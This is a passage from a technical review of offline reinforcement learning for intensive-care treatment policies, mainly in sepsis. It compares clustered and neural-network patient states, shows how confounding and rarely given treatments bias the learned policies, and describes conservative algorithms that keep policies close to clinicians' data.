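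### What researchers can check in a table

Every number in the table is a count of real patients, so a researcher can trace a strange recommendation to its source. Komorowski did this for state 2, whose patients had a high average blood pressure of about 100 and had accumulated about 20 litres of excess fluid. The policy recommended almost another litre in four hours, plus a vasopressor. Clinicians had chosen this combination in about eight of the 329 records in that state (2.4%). One of those eight patients (12.5%) went straight to the discharge state, compared with 3% of those who received the most common treatment.

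Komorowski then looked up that patient, who was still on vasopressors and large amounts of fluid when the data collection window closed. Because the patient was alive at 90 days, the table recorded the last treatment as leading directly to discharge. A bad recommendation thus depended heavily on a single patient and an arbitrary cut-off, which would have been much harder to discover with a neural network.

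A table also makes it easy to see support, meaning how often clinicians gave the recommended treatment to patients in the same state. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues point out that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They present this as evidence of safety, together with the rule that limited the policy to treatments clinicians had used reasonably often. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen a different treatment at least 95% of the time. Clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than half the time in only 15.6% of states.

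Another advantage is that the table has an exact solution. Each round of Bellman updates shrinks the distance between any two sets of Q-values to at most γ times what it was, so every starting point leads to the same answer. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) used 200 states and 30 treatments, so its table had only 6,000 Q-values and could be solved in a few minutes. The researchers repeated this for 100 resampled sets of patients, which let them list, for each state, the treatments that were clearly worse than the best one, those that were statistically hard to tell apart from it, and those nobody had tried.

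However, the solution is exact only for the table, which may describe patients badly. The resampling apparently kept the clusters fixed. If so, the confidence limits leave out any error from the clustering.

It is also harder than it looks to check whether the states satisfy the Markov assumption. As Riachi and colleagues describe, the AI Clinician team simulated 500 random walks from the transition table and recorded how long each stayed in a given state. The times fell off exponentially, as they should if the past doesn't matter, with a median correlation of 0.97. But any walk simulated from such a table has this property by construction, so the test would have come out well however real patients behaved. A more informative test would take real patients in the same state and ask whether those who had just arrived fared differently from those who had been there for twelve hours. (The team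 also compared simulated with actual mortality, which comes up in "What a simulator would check, and what can stand in for one".)

### The same records, different clusters

K-means starts from partly random centers and stops at the first arrangement it can't improve by small moves, so a different start can produce different groups. To test how much this affects treatment, Gottesman and colleagues divided their sepsis records into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with the same data and algorithm but new random starts. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% (±5%) of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original 100-cluster policy was 14% (±2%).

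Picking among 25 treatments at random would give 4% agreement, so the policies agreed more often than chance. Neighboring dose levels also count as disagreement, which makes the result look somewhat worse than it is clinically. Even so, a patient's recommended treatment depended largely on a medically irrelevant random number.

The AI Clinician had the same problem. Komorowski compared five of its 500 versions and found that each recommended a different mix of treatments. The clustering also affected the evaluation, because it determines which patients count as alike when researchers estimate what clinicians usually do. When the team evaluated a single policy with 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower confidence limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 332 of them, about two-thirds.

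Small changes in the data can also move a patient to another state. When Komorowski deleted 10% of the values in the eRI records at random, 28% of the records changed state, and when 20% were deleted, 43% did. About 9% of the eRI values were already missing, although most of the variables with the greatest influence on the states were nearly complete.

Some of those influential variables were not ones a clinician would choose. White cell count, chloride, sodium and weight all affected a record's state more than systolic blood pressure did. Standardizing gives every variable the same spread, so each has roughly the same influence on which records count as similar, whether or not it matters for the treatment.

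### When mild and severe patients share a state

Clusters can also be stable and still give the wrong advice. Suppose a state contains 800 mild patients and 200 severe ones. Of the mild patients, 5% die with or without a certain drug. Of the severe patients, 60% die without it and 40% with it. Clinicians can tell the two groups apart, and they treat 10% of the mild patients and 90% of the severe ones. The expected numbers are as follows:

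| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Severe | 180 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| Whole state | 260 | 76 (29%) | 740 | 48 (6.5%) |

The learner is given only the bottom row, where 29% of treated patients and 6.5% of untreated patients die, so it learns a policy of withholding the drug. That policy would result in 160 deaths (16%), compared with 120 (12%) if everyone were treated. The clinicians' decisions resulted in 124 deaths, 36 fewer than the learned policy would.

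More data of the same kind would not help, since a million patients would give the same percentages. An evaluation based on the same states would not reveal the error either. It would predict 6.5% mortality under the new policy, less than half the true figure.

Even a little mixing can produce this error. Suppose the state contains the 200 severe patients and only 20 mild ones, so that 91% of the patients are severe. Mortality is then about 40% among the treated and 34% among the untreated, so the advice is still wrong. This happens because clinicians leave so few severe patients untreated that the 18 untreated mild patients make up nearly half of the untreated group.

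Liu and colleagues describe this problem in sepsis data. When sicker patients share a state with healthier ones, the learned policy gives the sicker patients less fluid and vasopressor than they need. To reduce the mixing, the researchers reweighted the variables before clustering. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measurements most closely related to another set of variables, here the treatment given, the patient's survival, and whether the patient had sepsis or septic shock. They then clustered the records on the five strongest combinations.

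Liu and colleagues checked the result in the 15 states with the most septic shock. With ordinary clustering, patients in shock received much higher doses of vasopressor than other patients in the same state, which means clinicians were acting on a difference that the state had left out. With the new weights, the two groups' doses were much closer, though some mixing remained.

The check is useful for any set of states, but it has a limit. If clinicians treated everyone in a state identically, there would be no differently treated patients to compare them with. A good state needs some variation in treatment that is unrelated to how ill the patients are, and the records alone can't show that the remaining variation is unrelated to illness.

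Mixing can also make a treatment look too good if it occurs in the state patients move to. Komorowski found an example in state 722, whose patients were on high doses of both fluid and vasopressors. The policy recommended the highest vasopressor level with little fluid, which clinicians had chosen in only 13 of 955 records. These patients most often moved next to one of two states with low average severity and a mortality of 1% or 2%, so the treatment appeared to bring rapid recovery. But the median vasopressor dose of the 13 did not change. They were still seriously ill and had been grouped with mostly healthier patients.

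This may help explain why the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor rather than less. Komorowski and colleagues reply that a policy strongly biased towards healthy, untreated patients would mostly have recommended no drugs. That is a fair argument that this bias did not dominate, but it could still have been present, because the same table can contain errors in both directions.

### How many states

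Using more states reduces mixing but leaves fewer records in each state. The AI Clinician's 750 states had a median of 226 visits each in the training data, or about nine for each of the 25 treatments if they had been used equally. But clinicians gave no vasopressor in 83% of all steps, so a typical state would have fewer than 40 visits across the 20 treatments that include one, or about two per treatment.

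According to Komorowski, 72.5% of the 18,800 combinations of state and treatment never occurred, and another 8.8% occurred once. Removing rare combinations raised the share with no data to 80%.

Empty cells are easy to exclude, but cells with only a few patients can give misleading estimates. Suppose ten treatments each have a true survival rate of 80%, and clinicians tried each one on six patients. For any one treatment, the chance that all six patients survive is 26%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 95%. A learner that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose a treatment that has a perfect record by luck. The real tables show signs of this problem. Without the rule against rare combinations, the AI Clinician would have recommended vasopressors about 70% of the time in eRI.

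Researchers usually choose the number of states by a statistical rule, but different rules give different answers. For the AI Clinician, one standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity gave about 2,000 states, and another gave between 400 and 500. The team chose 750, which it considered fine enough to separate patients, and stayed below 1,000 to avoid nearly empty states. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (2021) used 400 for its discharge policy, after looking for the point where adding states stopped improving the fit much. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* chose the number with the lowest clustering loss, a rule that tends to favor the largest number tried because adding states nearly always reduces the loss.

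The policy depends on whether the patients in a cluster would respond alike to treatment, but all these rules measure only how similar their records are.

### Choosing the states by how well the policy does

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), researchers at the University of Michigan and Emory University, tuned the state definition along with their other settings in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They studied loop diuretics, drugs that make the body excrete excess fluid, using data from 36,570 hospital stays of adults who needed oxygen in their first 24 hours. The policy determined once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give the drug.

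Lee and colleagues' procedure, PROP-RL, first splits the 2015–2018 data into training and validation sets in ten random ways. For each split, a neural network compresses 243 features into a shorter description, and k-means groups the results into between 20 and 160 states. Lee and colleagues learned policies for these candidate state definitions, estimated each policy's value on the validation data, and averaged over the splits so that the choice would not depend on one lucky split. They selected a definition with 60 states, retrained the policy on all the 2015–2018 data, and tested it on stays from 2019.

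They also let the policy defer to clinicians in the 36 of 60 states where neither choice seemed to make much difference to the outcome. In 22 others, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did, and in the remaining two it recommended the other choice. On the 2019 data, estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the clinicians, a difference of 0.5 percentage points (95% interval from about 0 to 1.1).

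To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Lee and colleagues removed them in turn and reported the worst result. The gains below are in points of value, where one point corresponds to about half a percentage point of mortality:

| Data splits used for tuning | State definitions tried | Estimated gain over clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | −2.48 (−8.80 to 2.09) |
| One | Several | −0.04 (−0.63 to 0.55) |
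| Ten | One | 0.45 (−1.48 to 2.22) |
| Ten | Several | 1.03 (−0.05 to 2.10) |

Trying several state definitions improved the worst result with both one split and ten. With ten splits, the gain rose from 0.45 to 1.03, but the intervals overlap heavily. (The article's text gives −0.04 as the result for a fixed state definition, but its results table lists this figure for the version with a single split.) The comparison also seems to favor the full procedure because it produces only one policy, while a fixed definition can produce a different policy for each split and the table reports the worst of them.

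Tuning the states therefore probably made the result more reliable, but deferring to clinicians mattered more. Without that deferral, the team could not evaluate the policy from any version, because the effective sample size stayed below 10% of the validation set.

The problem was also much easier than sepsis. The 60 states averaged 3,769 patient-days each in the development data, with only two possible treatments, or nearly 1,900 patient-days per combination of state and treatment. A typical state of the AI Clinician had about nine per combination. With 25 treatments and fewer patients, the same tuning would be based on much less data.

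Even with this much data, patients in the same state may differ in ways that affect their outcomes. In the two states where the policy disagreed with most clinicians, it always recommended the diuretic, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time. Patients in these states were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which Lee and colleagues think may explain the clinicians' reluctance. If clinicians withheld the drug mainly from the frailest of these patients, the untreated group would have done worse anyway, and part of the drug's apparent benefit would come from grouping frailer and less frail patients in the same state.

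## Describing the patient with continuous measurements

Clustering can separate two patients whose blood pressure differs by a single point, and it results in identical advice for patients at opposite ends of a cluster. Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping the measurements as a list of numbers, called a vector, and replacing the table of Q-values with a function that takes the vector as input.

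### From a table to a network

The function is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. In Raghu and colleagues' 2017 sepsis model, the network takes 47 measurements from one four-hour window and returns 25 Q-values, one for each combination of fluid and vasopressor levels. Each training step adjusts the weights to move Q(s, a) towards the target, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

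Adjusting a Q-value estimate in a network changes weights that all patients share, so the estimates for similar patients usually move too, whereas in a table it changes only one cell. A record of a patient with a blood pressure of 58 therefore helps estimate the Q-values of a patient with a pressure of 60, but the two can still end up with different values. Patients with mild and severe illness who would have shared a cluster can also get separate estimates, provided the vector of measurements contains something that distinguishes them.

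The targets come from the network itself, so they shift during training and can diverge. Raghu and colleagues used several standard remedies. They calculated the targets with a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally. They used one copy to choose the next treatment and the other to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation. They also split the network into one part that estimates how well the patient is doing and another that estimates how much each treatment adds. Finally, they penalized Q-values beyond ±15, the rewards for survival and death. No policy can have a value outside that range, but a network can produce such estimates, unlike a table of averaged outcomes.

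The team also trained a second policy on a compressed state. For this they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. The values in the middle layer then serve as the state. The estimates were as follows:

| Policy | Estimated value | Estimated hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.87 | 13.9% ± 0.5 |
| Network on the raw measurements | 10.16 | 12.8% ± 0.5 |
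| Network on the autoencoder's state | 10.73 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |

The best policy's estimated mortality is 2.7 percentage points lower than the clinicians'. The reduction of "up to 3.6%" in the paper's abstract matches the difference between the top of the clinicians' range (14.4%) and the bottom of the best policy's range (10.8%). To convert values into mortality, the team used a curve fitted to patients under the clinicians' policy, with Q-values from a table of 1,250 clusters, so the result for continuous states still depends on a clustered model.

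Another check compares the fluid doses patients received with those the policy recommended. If the recommendations are good, mortality should be lowest where the two match. With the autoencoder's state, mortality was instead lower the further the actual doses were from the recommended ones. Both checks are crude, but the policy with the best estimated value did worse on this one than the policy trained on raw measurements.

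### Why one moment is not enough

Suppose two patients both have a mean blood pressure of 65 at noon, but one patient's pressure has risen from 55 after a litre of fluid, while the other's has fallen from 80 even as a nurse doubled the vasopressor dose. If their other measurements are alike, Raghu and colleagues' network recommends the same treatment for both. Its 47 inputs include urine output and mechanical ventilation, but not earlier doses of fluid or vasopressor, except to the extent that the SOFA score reflects them.

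This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The patient's true condition is hidden, the measurements give only indirect evidence of it, and the history adds further evidence. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared controllers with and without memory on simulated cancer patients. Memory helped little when the controllers received the simulated patient's complete state, but controllers with memory did much better when the measurements were incomplete and noisy. Hospital records are closer to the second case, though no one can run the same comparison on them.

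*An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists how 15 earlier studies represented the patient's state. Four used only the latest measurements. Another combined the measurements from the last four time windows, which is simple but produces nearly 200 numbers and omits everything more than 16 hours old.

### When a test is missing

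When researchers carry the last value forward to fill a gap, a lactate of 4.0 from twenty hours ago looks the same as one from ten minutes ago. Raghu and colleagues instead filled gaps with values from the most similar records, after excluding patients who lacked eight or more of the 47 variables. Both methods produce a complete vector that no longer shows which values were measured.

Clinicians order more tests for patients who worry them, so a missing test can be a sign of stability. In *Missingness as Stability*, Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019) studied 8,983 intensive-care patients on heparin, whose clotting time clinicians try to keep between 40 and 80 seconds. They compared the clotting times before and after each check. The median change was 27 seconds when clinicians had not ordered a prothrombin time, a further clotting test, and 35 seconds when they had. Changes were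 also smaller when liver tests were missing.

Fleming and colleagues then added a flag to the state for every value that was originally missing. The estimated value of the learned policy improved under all four evaluation methods they tried, for example from −2.16 to −2.05, but the standard deviation was about 0.25 and none of the gains was significant. Flags are easy enough to add that they are worth including anyway. Xu and colleagues include the time since the last observation in the state, which also distinguishes recent values from old ones.

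Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, go further. Their method lets an old value fade towards the average for all patients:

filled value = ξ × last value + (1 − ξ) × average

The weight ξ starts near 1 and falls with time, at a rate the network learns for each variable. If the last lactate was 4.0 and the average is 2.0, the filled value is 3.0 when ξ has fallen to 0.5. The state also includes how often clinicians have measured each variable and how recently they have written notes.

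On MIMIC-III, Liang and colleagues estimated a value of 0.679 for their policy and 0.528 for the clinicians', with rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death. Without the notes, their policy scored 0.574, so the notes accounted for most of the gain over the clinicians. This is plausible, since a nurse may write down a worry that no measurement shows. Liang and colleagues point out that the record still lacks spoken communication and some bedside assessments.

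The gaps between measurements reflect a hospital's habits as well as how sick the patient is. If a hospital starts measuring lactate every six hours in everyone, a recent measurement no longer means that someone was worried, and a policy that relies on this signal will be wrong about the patient's condition.

### Turning a history into a state

An encoder compresses a patient's history into a fixed-length vector. Raghu and colleagues' autoencoder is a simple example, but it uses a single window and has no memory.

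A recurrent network passes a vector from one window to the next and updates it each time:

new state = f(old state, new measurements, last treatment)

The common versions, LSTM and GRU, use learned "gates" to control how much of the old vector remains. The two patients with a pressure of 65 can now have different states because the calculation includes their earlier pressures and doses.

Models based on differential equations let the state change continuously instead of once per window. Between measurements, an ODE-RNN changes the state according to a learned equation, and it corrects the state at each new measurement. A neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE) fits a smooth curve through the measurements and changes the state as the curve changes. Both suit measurements at irregular times, although Killian and colleagues ran their ODE-RNN on data they had already binned into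 time windows and filled in where values were missing.

The smooth curve can reintroduce look-ahead. When a standard cubic spline is fitted to a whole stay, its value at each step depends partly on later measurements, so researchers have to refit it at each step using only past values. Killian and colleagues rejected a related model, the latent ODE, because its encoder runs backwards through the stay and would carry later observations into the first state.

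Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine all earlier windows at once by giving each one a weight, a method called attention. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists transformers with recurrent and differential-equation models as ways to deal with partial observation. A model can also use attention without combining earlier windows. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* applies it to the 30 features of a single window, so the past enters only through features such as earlier treatment.

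Nobody can label a patient's true condition, so researchers train encoders on a substitute task, usually predicting the next window's measurements from the state and the treatment. Sun and Tang also train their encoder to reconstruct the current measurements.

### Seven encoders on the same patients

Killian and colleagues compared seven encoders on 19,418 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 33 measurements per window and the usual 25 treatments. They tried vectors of 4 to 256 numbers, with five random starts for each. They then used the same algorithm to train a policy on each encoder's states, and estimated the policy's value by importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched the policy.

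| Encoder | Lowest prediction error | Policy, compared with the memoryless autoencoder's |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module (recurrent) | 0.465 | Worse |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.466 | Better |
| Approximate information state (recurrent) | 0.468 | Better |
| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | Worse |
| Autoencoder without memory | 0.480 | – |
| Neural CDE | 0.489 | Much better |
| Deep signature transform (recurrent, with summaries of the path's shape) | 0.586 | Worse |

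The measurements are standardized, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Memory reduced the error only from 0.480 to about 0.466. This may be partly because many of the "next" measurements are old values carried forward, which are easy to predict without history.

An encoder's prediction error was a poor guide to the quality of its policy. The neural CDE had the second-highest error and by far the best policy, while the encoder with the lowest error led to a worse policy than the autoencoder without memory. Prediction stopped improving once vectors were longer than 64 numbers, and then got worse. Adding age, sex, weight, ventilation and readmission generally improved prediction and gave every encoder except the ODE-RNN its best policy.

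The ranking of the policies is less certain than the prediction errors. Killian and colleagues present the best policy for each encoder, chosen by its performance on the test patients, so some of the neural CDE's lead could be luck. Their results support giving the policy some memory but are weak evidence for any particular kind.

### Tying the state to severity scores

Killian and colleagues also tried to make the states more clinically meaningful. They rewarded the encoder for producing numbers that correlate with three severity scores, SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS:

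loss = prediction error − λ × correlation with the scores

The weight λ sets how much the correlation counts. With most encoders, survivors and non-survivors became easier to tell apart, but prediction got slightly worse and the policies did not improve.

In *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao (2025) argues that unstable training had hidden the benefit of neural CDEs. A neural CDE can fail numerically during training, and the error then rises on both the training and validation patients, whereas in ordinary overfitting it rises on the validation patients while still falling on the training patients. Gao therefore stopped training once the error was low and had stayed nearly flat for 30 passes through the data, and the correlation with the acuity scores exceeded 0.7.

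With this rule, the policy reached an estimated value of 0.92, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. Without the severity scores it reached 0.64, and Gao cites about 0.775 for earlier work. Without discounting, 0.92 would mean a mortality of 4%, compared with 9.2% in the records. A policy based on an overtrained encoder scored 0.0000003, probably because hardly any patient's treatment matched the policy, which left almost nothing to average. Taken literally, that score would mean that half of the weighted patients died.

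Gao's diagnosis of unstable training is convincing because the rising errors are visible without estimating the policy's value. The figure of 0.92 is less convincing. Gao tried 72 combinations of vector size, learning rate and λ, with up to 256 stopping rules, kept the one with the highest estimated value, and reported values from the same validation patients. Searching that widely with a noisy measure will turn up a high score even if the settings make little real difference. Gradient clipping, a routine safeguard against unstable training, lowered the score to 0.65. Gao lists the high variance of importance sampling as a limitation.

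### What a good prediction can leave out

Lu and colleagues explain that a state used for treatment decisions has to retain both the confounders and the effect modifiers (characteristics that change how much a treatment helps). Recurrent encoders are not trained to retain either. Zhao makes the same point about effect modifiers for compact predictive states in general.

An encoder can easily lose an effect modifier. Suppose one patient in ten has a weak heart, and fluid lowers these patients' oxygen level by one standard deviation but doesn't change anyone else's. Clinicians give fluid in a fifth of all windows. An encoder that drops all trace of the heart condition can only predict the average fall of 0.1 for everyone who gets fluid. In those windows, this adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the squared error for oxygen. Averaged over all windows and 33 measurements, the total error rises by 0.09 ×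 0.2 / 33, or about 0.0005.

In Killian and colleagues' experiment, the basic recurrent network's error varied by about 0.002 between random starts. Nobody would notice a difference of 0.0005 amid that variation, even though the heart condition determines whether fluid harms the patient.

Severity scores don't solve this problem, because two equally ill patients can respond to fluid in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues adjust the encoder and the policy together in the last stage of training, so the reward somewhat influences what the state retains, but each stay provides only one outcome to learn from, survival or death.

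Researchers can check for lost confounders by predicting the clinicians' treatment twice, once from the full history and once from the encoded state. If the prediction from the full history is clearly more accurate, the encoder has dropped information that clinicians acted on. Lost effect modifiers are harder to check for, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment.

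### Values for treatments nobody gave

A table has an empty cell wherever clinicians never gave a treatment in some state, but a network returns 25 numbers for every patient, and its output doesn't show whether a value is based on hundreds of similar patients or none. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) notes that gaps in the data bias the estimated values and that approximating the Q-function makes the bias worse.

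The Bellman equation then spreads these errors. Its target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so if the network happens to overestimate one untried dose, that dose becomes the maximum and raises the values of earlier states as well. (Several algorithms limit this by keeping the policy near the clinicians' choices, as described in "Learning a policy that stays close to the data".)

Continuous states can therefore have the same problem as clusters that mix mild and severe patients. If clinicians left few severe patients untreated, a network estimates how such patients would do without treatment by extrapolating from milder ones, which can make withholding treatment look safe.

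Support also becomes harder to measure, because no two vectors are alike and we can't count how often clinicians gave a treatment in the same state. Sun and Tang instead find the recorded steps whose states are nearest to the patient's and estimate the probability of each treatment from how often clinicians chose it there. If 3 of the 100 nearest records contain the recommended dose, its estimated probability is 3%. They also tried estimating these probabilities with a neural network, but it led to low effective sample sizes, so they evaluated all their policies with the nearest-neighbor estimate.

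This estimate has two weaknesses. Even a very unusual patient has some nearest records, so researchers should also check how similar those records are to the patient. And if the encoder has discarded information about the heart condition, patients with weak and healthy hearts can count as neighbors, so a dose can seem well supported for a patient with a weak heart even though only patients with healthy hearts received it.

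The choice of encoder can also change the recommendations directly. Lu and colleagues compared LSTM and GRU encoders, which perform about equally well on many tasks. They had no reason to prefer either one, but the learned policy was sensitive to this choice too.

Clinicians can't easily inspect such a state. Komorowski traced a strange AI Clinician recommendation to a single patient, but a vector of 64 learned numbers isn't linked to particular patients and has no clinical labels. Researchers often plot the vectors in two dimensions and color them by SOFA score, as Killian and colleagues and Gao do. The plots show whether the state reflects severity but not why the policy chose a dose. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* has a language model write a justification for each recommendation. The language model receives the treatment after the system has chosen it, so a plausible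 justification isn't evidence of how the system made its choice.

### Exact doses or dose levels

The models so far keep the patient's measurements continuous but still choose among dose levels. These levels vary between studies. In Gao's grid, the top fluid level starts at 530 mL in four hours, while in Sun and Tang's it starts at 2,000 mL. A patient who receives 600 mL is therefore at level 4 in the first study and level 2 in the second.

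Dose combinations also multiply quickly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to set separate doses for fluid and three classes of vasopressor, and to decide whether to give hydrocortisone. Five levels per dose would give 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, but they had only 6,660 patients. They used exact doses instead of levels, and an LSTM to summarize the history.

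When doses can take any value, the program can't list every option and pick the one with the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues trained one network to propose doses that clinicians might have given, a second to adjust them within a fixed limit, and a third to choose the best. The policy imitates clinicians if it gets one proposal and can't adjust it, but with unlimited proposals and adjustments it searches all possible doses, including ones that nobody has tried. They warn that extrapolation errors are worse with continuous states and several doses at once.

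The resulting policy gave about as much fluid as clinicians did, but larger doses of the first two classes of vasopressor and smaller doses of the third. The evidence that this policy would help patients is weak. Mortality was mostly lower among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but very ill patients often receive extreme doses and die more often whatever the policy recommends.

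To use importance sampling with exact doses, researchers have to decide how close a recorded dose must be to the recommended one to count as a match, which brings back a kind of dose level during evaluation. Exact doses are therefore most useful when small differences matter clinically and the records contain many doses near the recommended one. For a coarse question, such as whether to start a vasopressor, a policy with only a few dose levels is easier to check.

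### Choosing between clusters and vectors

There is little evidence that continuous states alone lead to better sepsis policies. Liang and colleagues estimated the value of several earlier methods on MIMIC-III. Raghu and colleagues' continuous-state network scored 0.476 and the AI Clinician 0.487, both below the clinicians' 0.528. The order was the same on MIMIC-IV and on eICU, a database from many American hospitals. This was not a controlled comparison, because each method kept its own treatments and time steps.

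Some studies combine the two approaches by clustering a learned vector, so that the state reflects the patient's history and researchers can still count patients and treatments. Lee and colleagues did this for their diuretic policy. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses clusters to sort new patients into risk groups on admission, and applies the learned policy to those at intermediate risk or with earlier intensive-care records. These clusters are easy to inspect, and they show an alarming problem, which is that the low-risk group, supposedly in need of no intervention, can include clusters with a mortality of up to 40%.

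| | Clusters and a table | Vector and a network | Clusters of a learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Needs many patients for each treatment in each state | Similar patients share data, but recommended doses still need examples nearby | As for clusters, plus enough data to train the encoder |
| Length of history | Short, unless researchers add summaries of the past | Long, if the encoder has memory | Long, if the encoder has memory |
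| Number of treatments | A few | Dozens, or exact doses | A few |
| Inspection | Researchers can trace each value to patients | Indirect, through similar patients | Researchers can trace values, but the reason for the grouping is unclear |
| Typical failure | Mixes patients who need different treatment | Overestimates treatments that clinicians rarely gave | The encoder drops a difference, and the clusters then mix the patients |
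| Warning signs | Sicker patients in a state get more treatment; a new random start changes the policy | Impossible Q-values; a new encoder or random start changes the policy; few neighbors received the dose | Raw measurements still predict treatment within a cluster |

For a decision between two treatments with data from tens of thousands of patients, clusters are the better starting point because researchers can trace every recommendation to actual cases. When there are 25 treatments and the response depends on earlier doses, a table has too few patients per entry, and a recurrent network is easier to justify. Even then, a clustered policy is worth training on the same patients. Where the two policies disagree, researchers can look up how often clinicians gave each recommended dose to similar patients and have clinicians read those patients' charts.

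## Learning a policy that stays close to the data

Ordinary Q-learning can assign the highest value to a treatment that almost nobody received, whether it uses a table or a neural network. It then recommends that treatment because it always picks the option with the highest value. Most offline algorithms are designed to prevent this without merely copying what clinicians did.

### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

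In the earlier example of perfect records by luck, every treatment was equally rare. Suppose instead that 100 patients share a state, and each of eleven treatments would save 80% of them. Clinicians gave the usual treatment to 50 patients and each of the other ten treatments to five. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, every treatment has a true value of 60.

For each rare treatment, the chance that all five patients survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and if they do, its estimated value is 100. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten rare treatments is about 98%. The usual treatment would match it only if all 50 of its patients survived, and the chance of that is about one in 70,000. Q-learning will therefore almost always recommend a rare treatment and predict that everyone survives, although 20% of patients will still die.

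The choice does no harm here because all the treatments are equally good. But if the rare treatments saved only 60% of patients, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one had a perfect record, and a learner that recommended it would double mortality.

With a fixed set of records, the learner can't correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it. In a game, it would try the action again and lower the estimate after seeing the result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that overestimation can even help in that setting, because it leads the learner to collect data where its estimates are least certain.

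In an experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, two learners used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert, and the learner soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, while its value estimates grew out of control. Even a million steps of expert data did not prevent this.

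Fujimoto and colleagues show that when Q-values are stored in a table, a treatment with no records in a given state keeps its initial Q-value there. This helps explain why Gottesman and colleagues obtained policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Suppose 60% of these patients die despite aggressive treatment, which gives that treatment a value of −20. If every Q-value starts at zero and none of these patients received minimal treatment, its value stays at zero, so the policy recommends it. A network has no such fixed starting value, but extrapolating from milder patients can have the same effect.

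### Dropping rare treatments

The simplest remedy is to remove rarely used treatments from the policy's options before learning. Komorowski and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician. In about two-thirds of its states, clinicians had chosen the treatment it recommended more than 5% of the time.

In a state of median size, a 5% share is only about 11 visits. If ten treatments each had a true survival rate of 80% and 11 patients, there would be a 59% chance that at least one treatment had no deaths. Even with 50 patients each, the highest observed survival rate among the ten would average roughly 88%. A minimum count therefore reduces the overestimation but doesn't remove it, and researchers should state the count as well as the percentage.

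### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Batch-constrained Q-learning builds the restriction into the algorithm. A separate model, G, estimates how likely clinicians are to give each treatment in each state. In the version for a fixed list of actions, which Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a treatment is allowed only if

G(a | s) / (probability of the most common treatment in s) > τ

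The algorithm takes the maximum over allowed treatments only, both in calculating the Bellman target and in making its final recommendation. It is ordinary Q-learning when τ = 0 and imitates the clinicians when τ = 1.

In the state with 100 patients, the usual treatment has a probability of 50% and each rare one 5%, a ratio of 0.1, so a threshold of τ = 0.3 excludes all ten rare treatments. But the rule depends on relative frequency. If clinicians had instead divided the 100 patients evenly among 20 treatments, every ratio would be 1 and the rule would allow all 20, although each would still have only five patients. The rule therefore gives the least protection in states where clinicians disagree most, which are also the states where a learned policy would be most useful.

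The 2018 paper includes a proof that the table version does at least as well as the policy behind the data, from any state in the data. The proof requires that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The 2019 team tested the method on Atari video games, where the algorithms learned from ten million recorded steps by a partly trained player. Most of the other algorithms did worse than that player. Batch-constrained Q-learning did as well as or better than the player did without its random moves. The team likens the method to a robust form of imitation.

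Several of the medical studies described earlier use this approach. Killian and colleagues used the version for fixed actions in their comparison of encoders, and Fatemi and colleagues adapted the method to irregular clinic visits for warfarin. The 2018 version, for continuous actions, has the same three-part structure as Wang and colleagues' model for exact sepsis doses.

### Conservative Q-learning

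Conservative Q-learning allows every treatment but lowers the values of those that the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each recorded step, the usual version minimizes

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded a)] + ½ [Q(s, recorded a) − target]²

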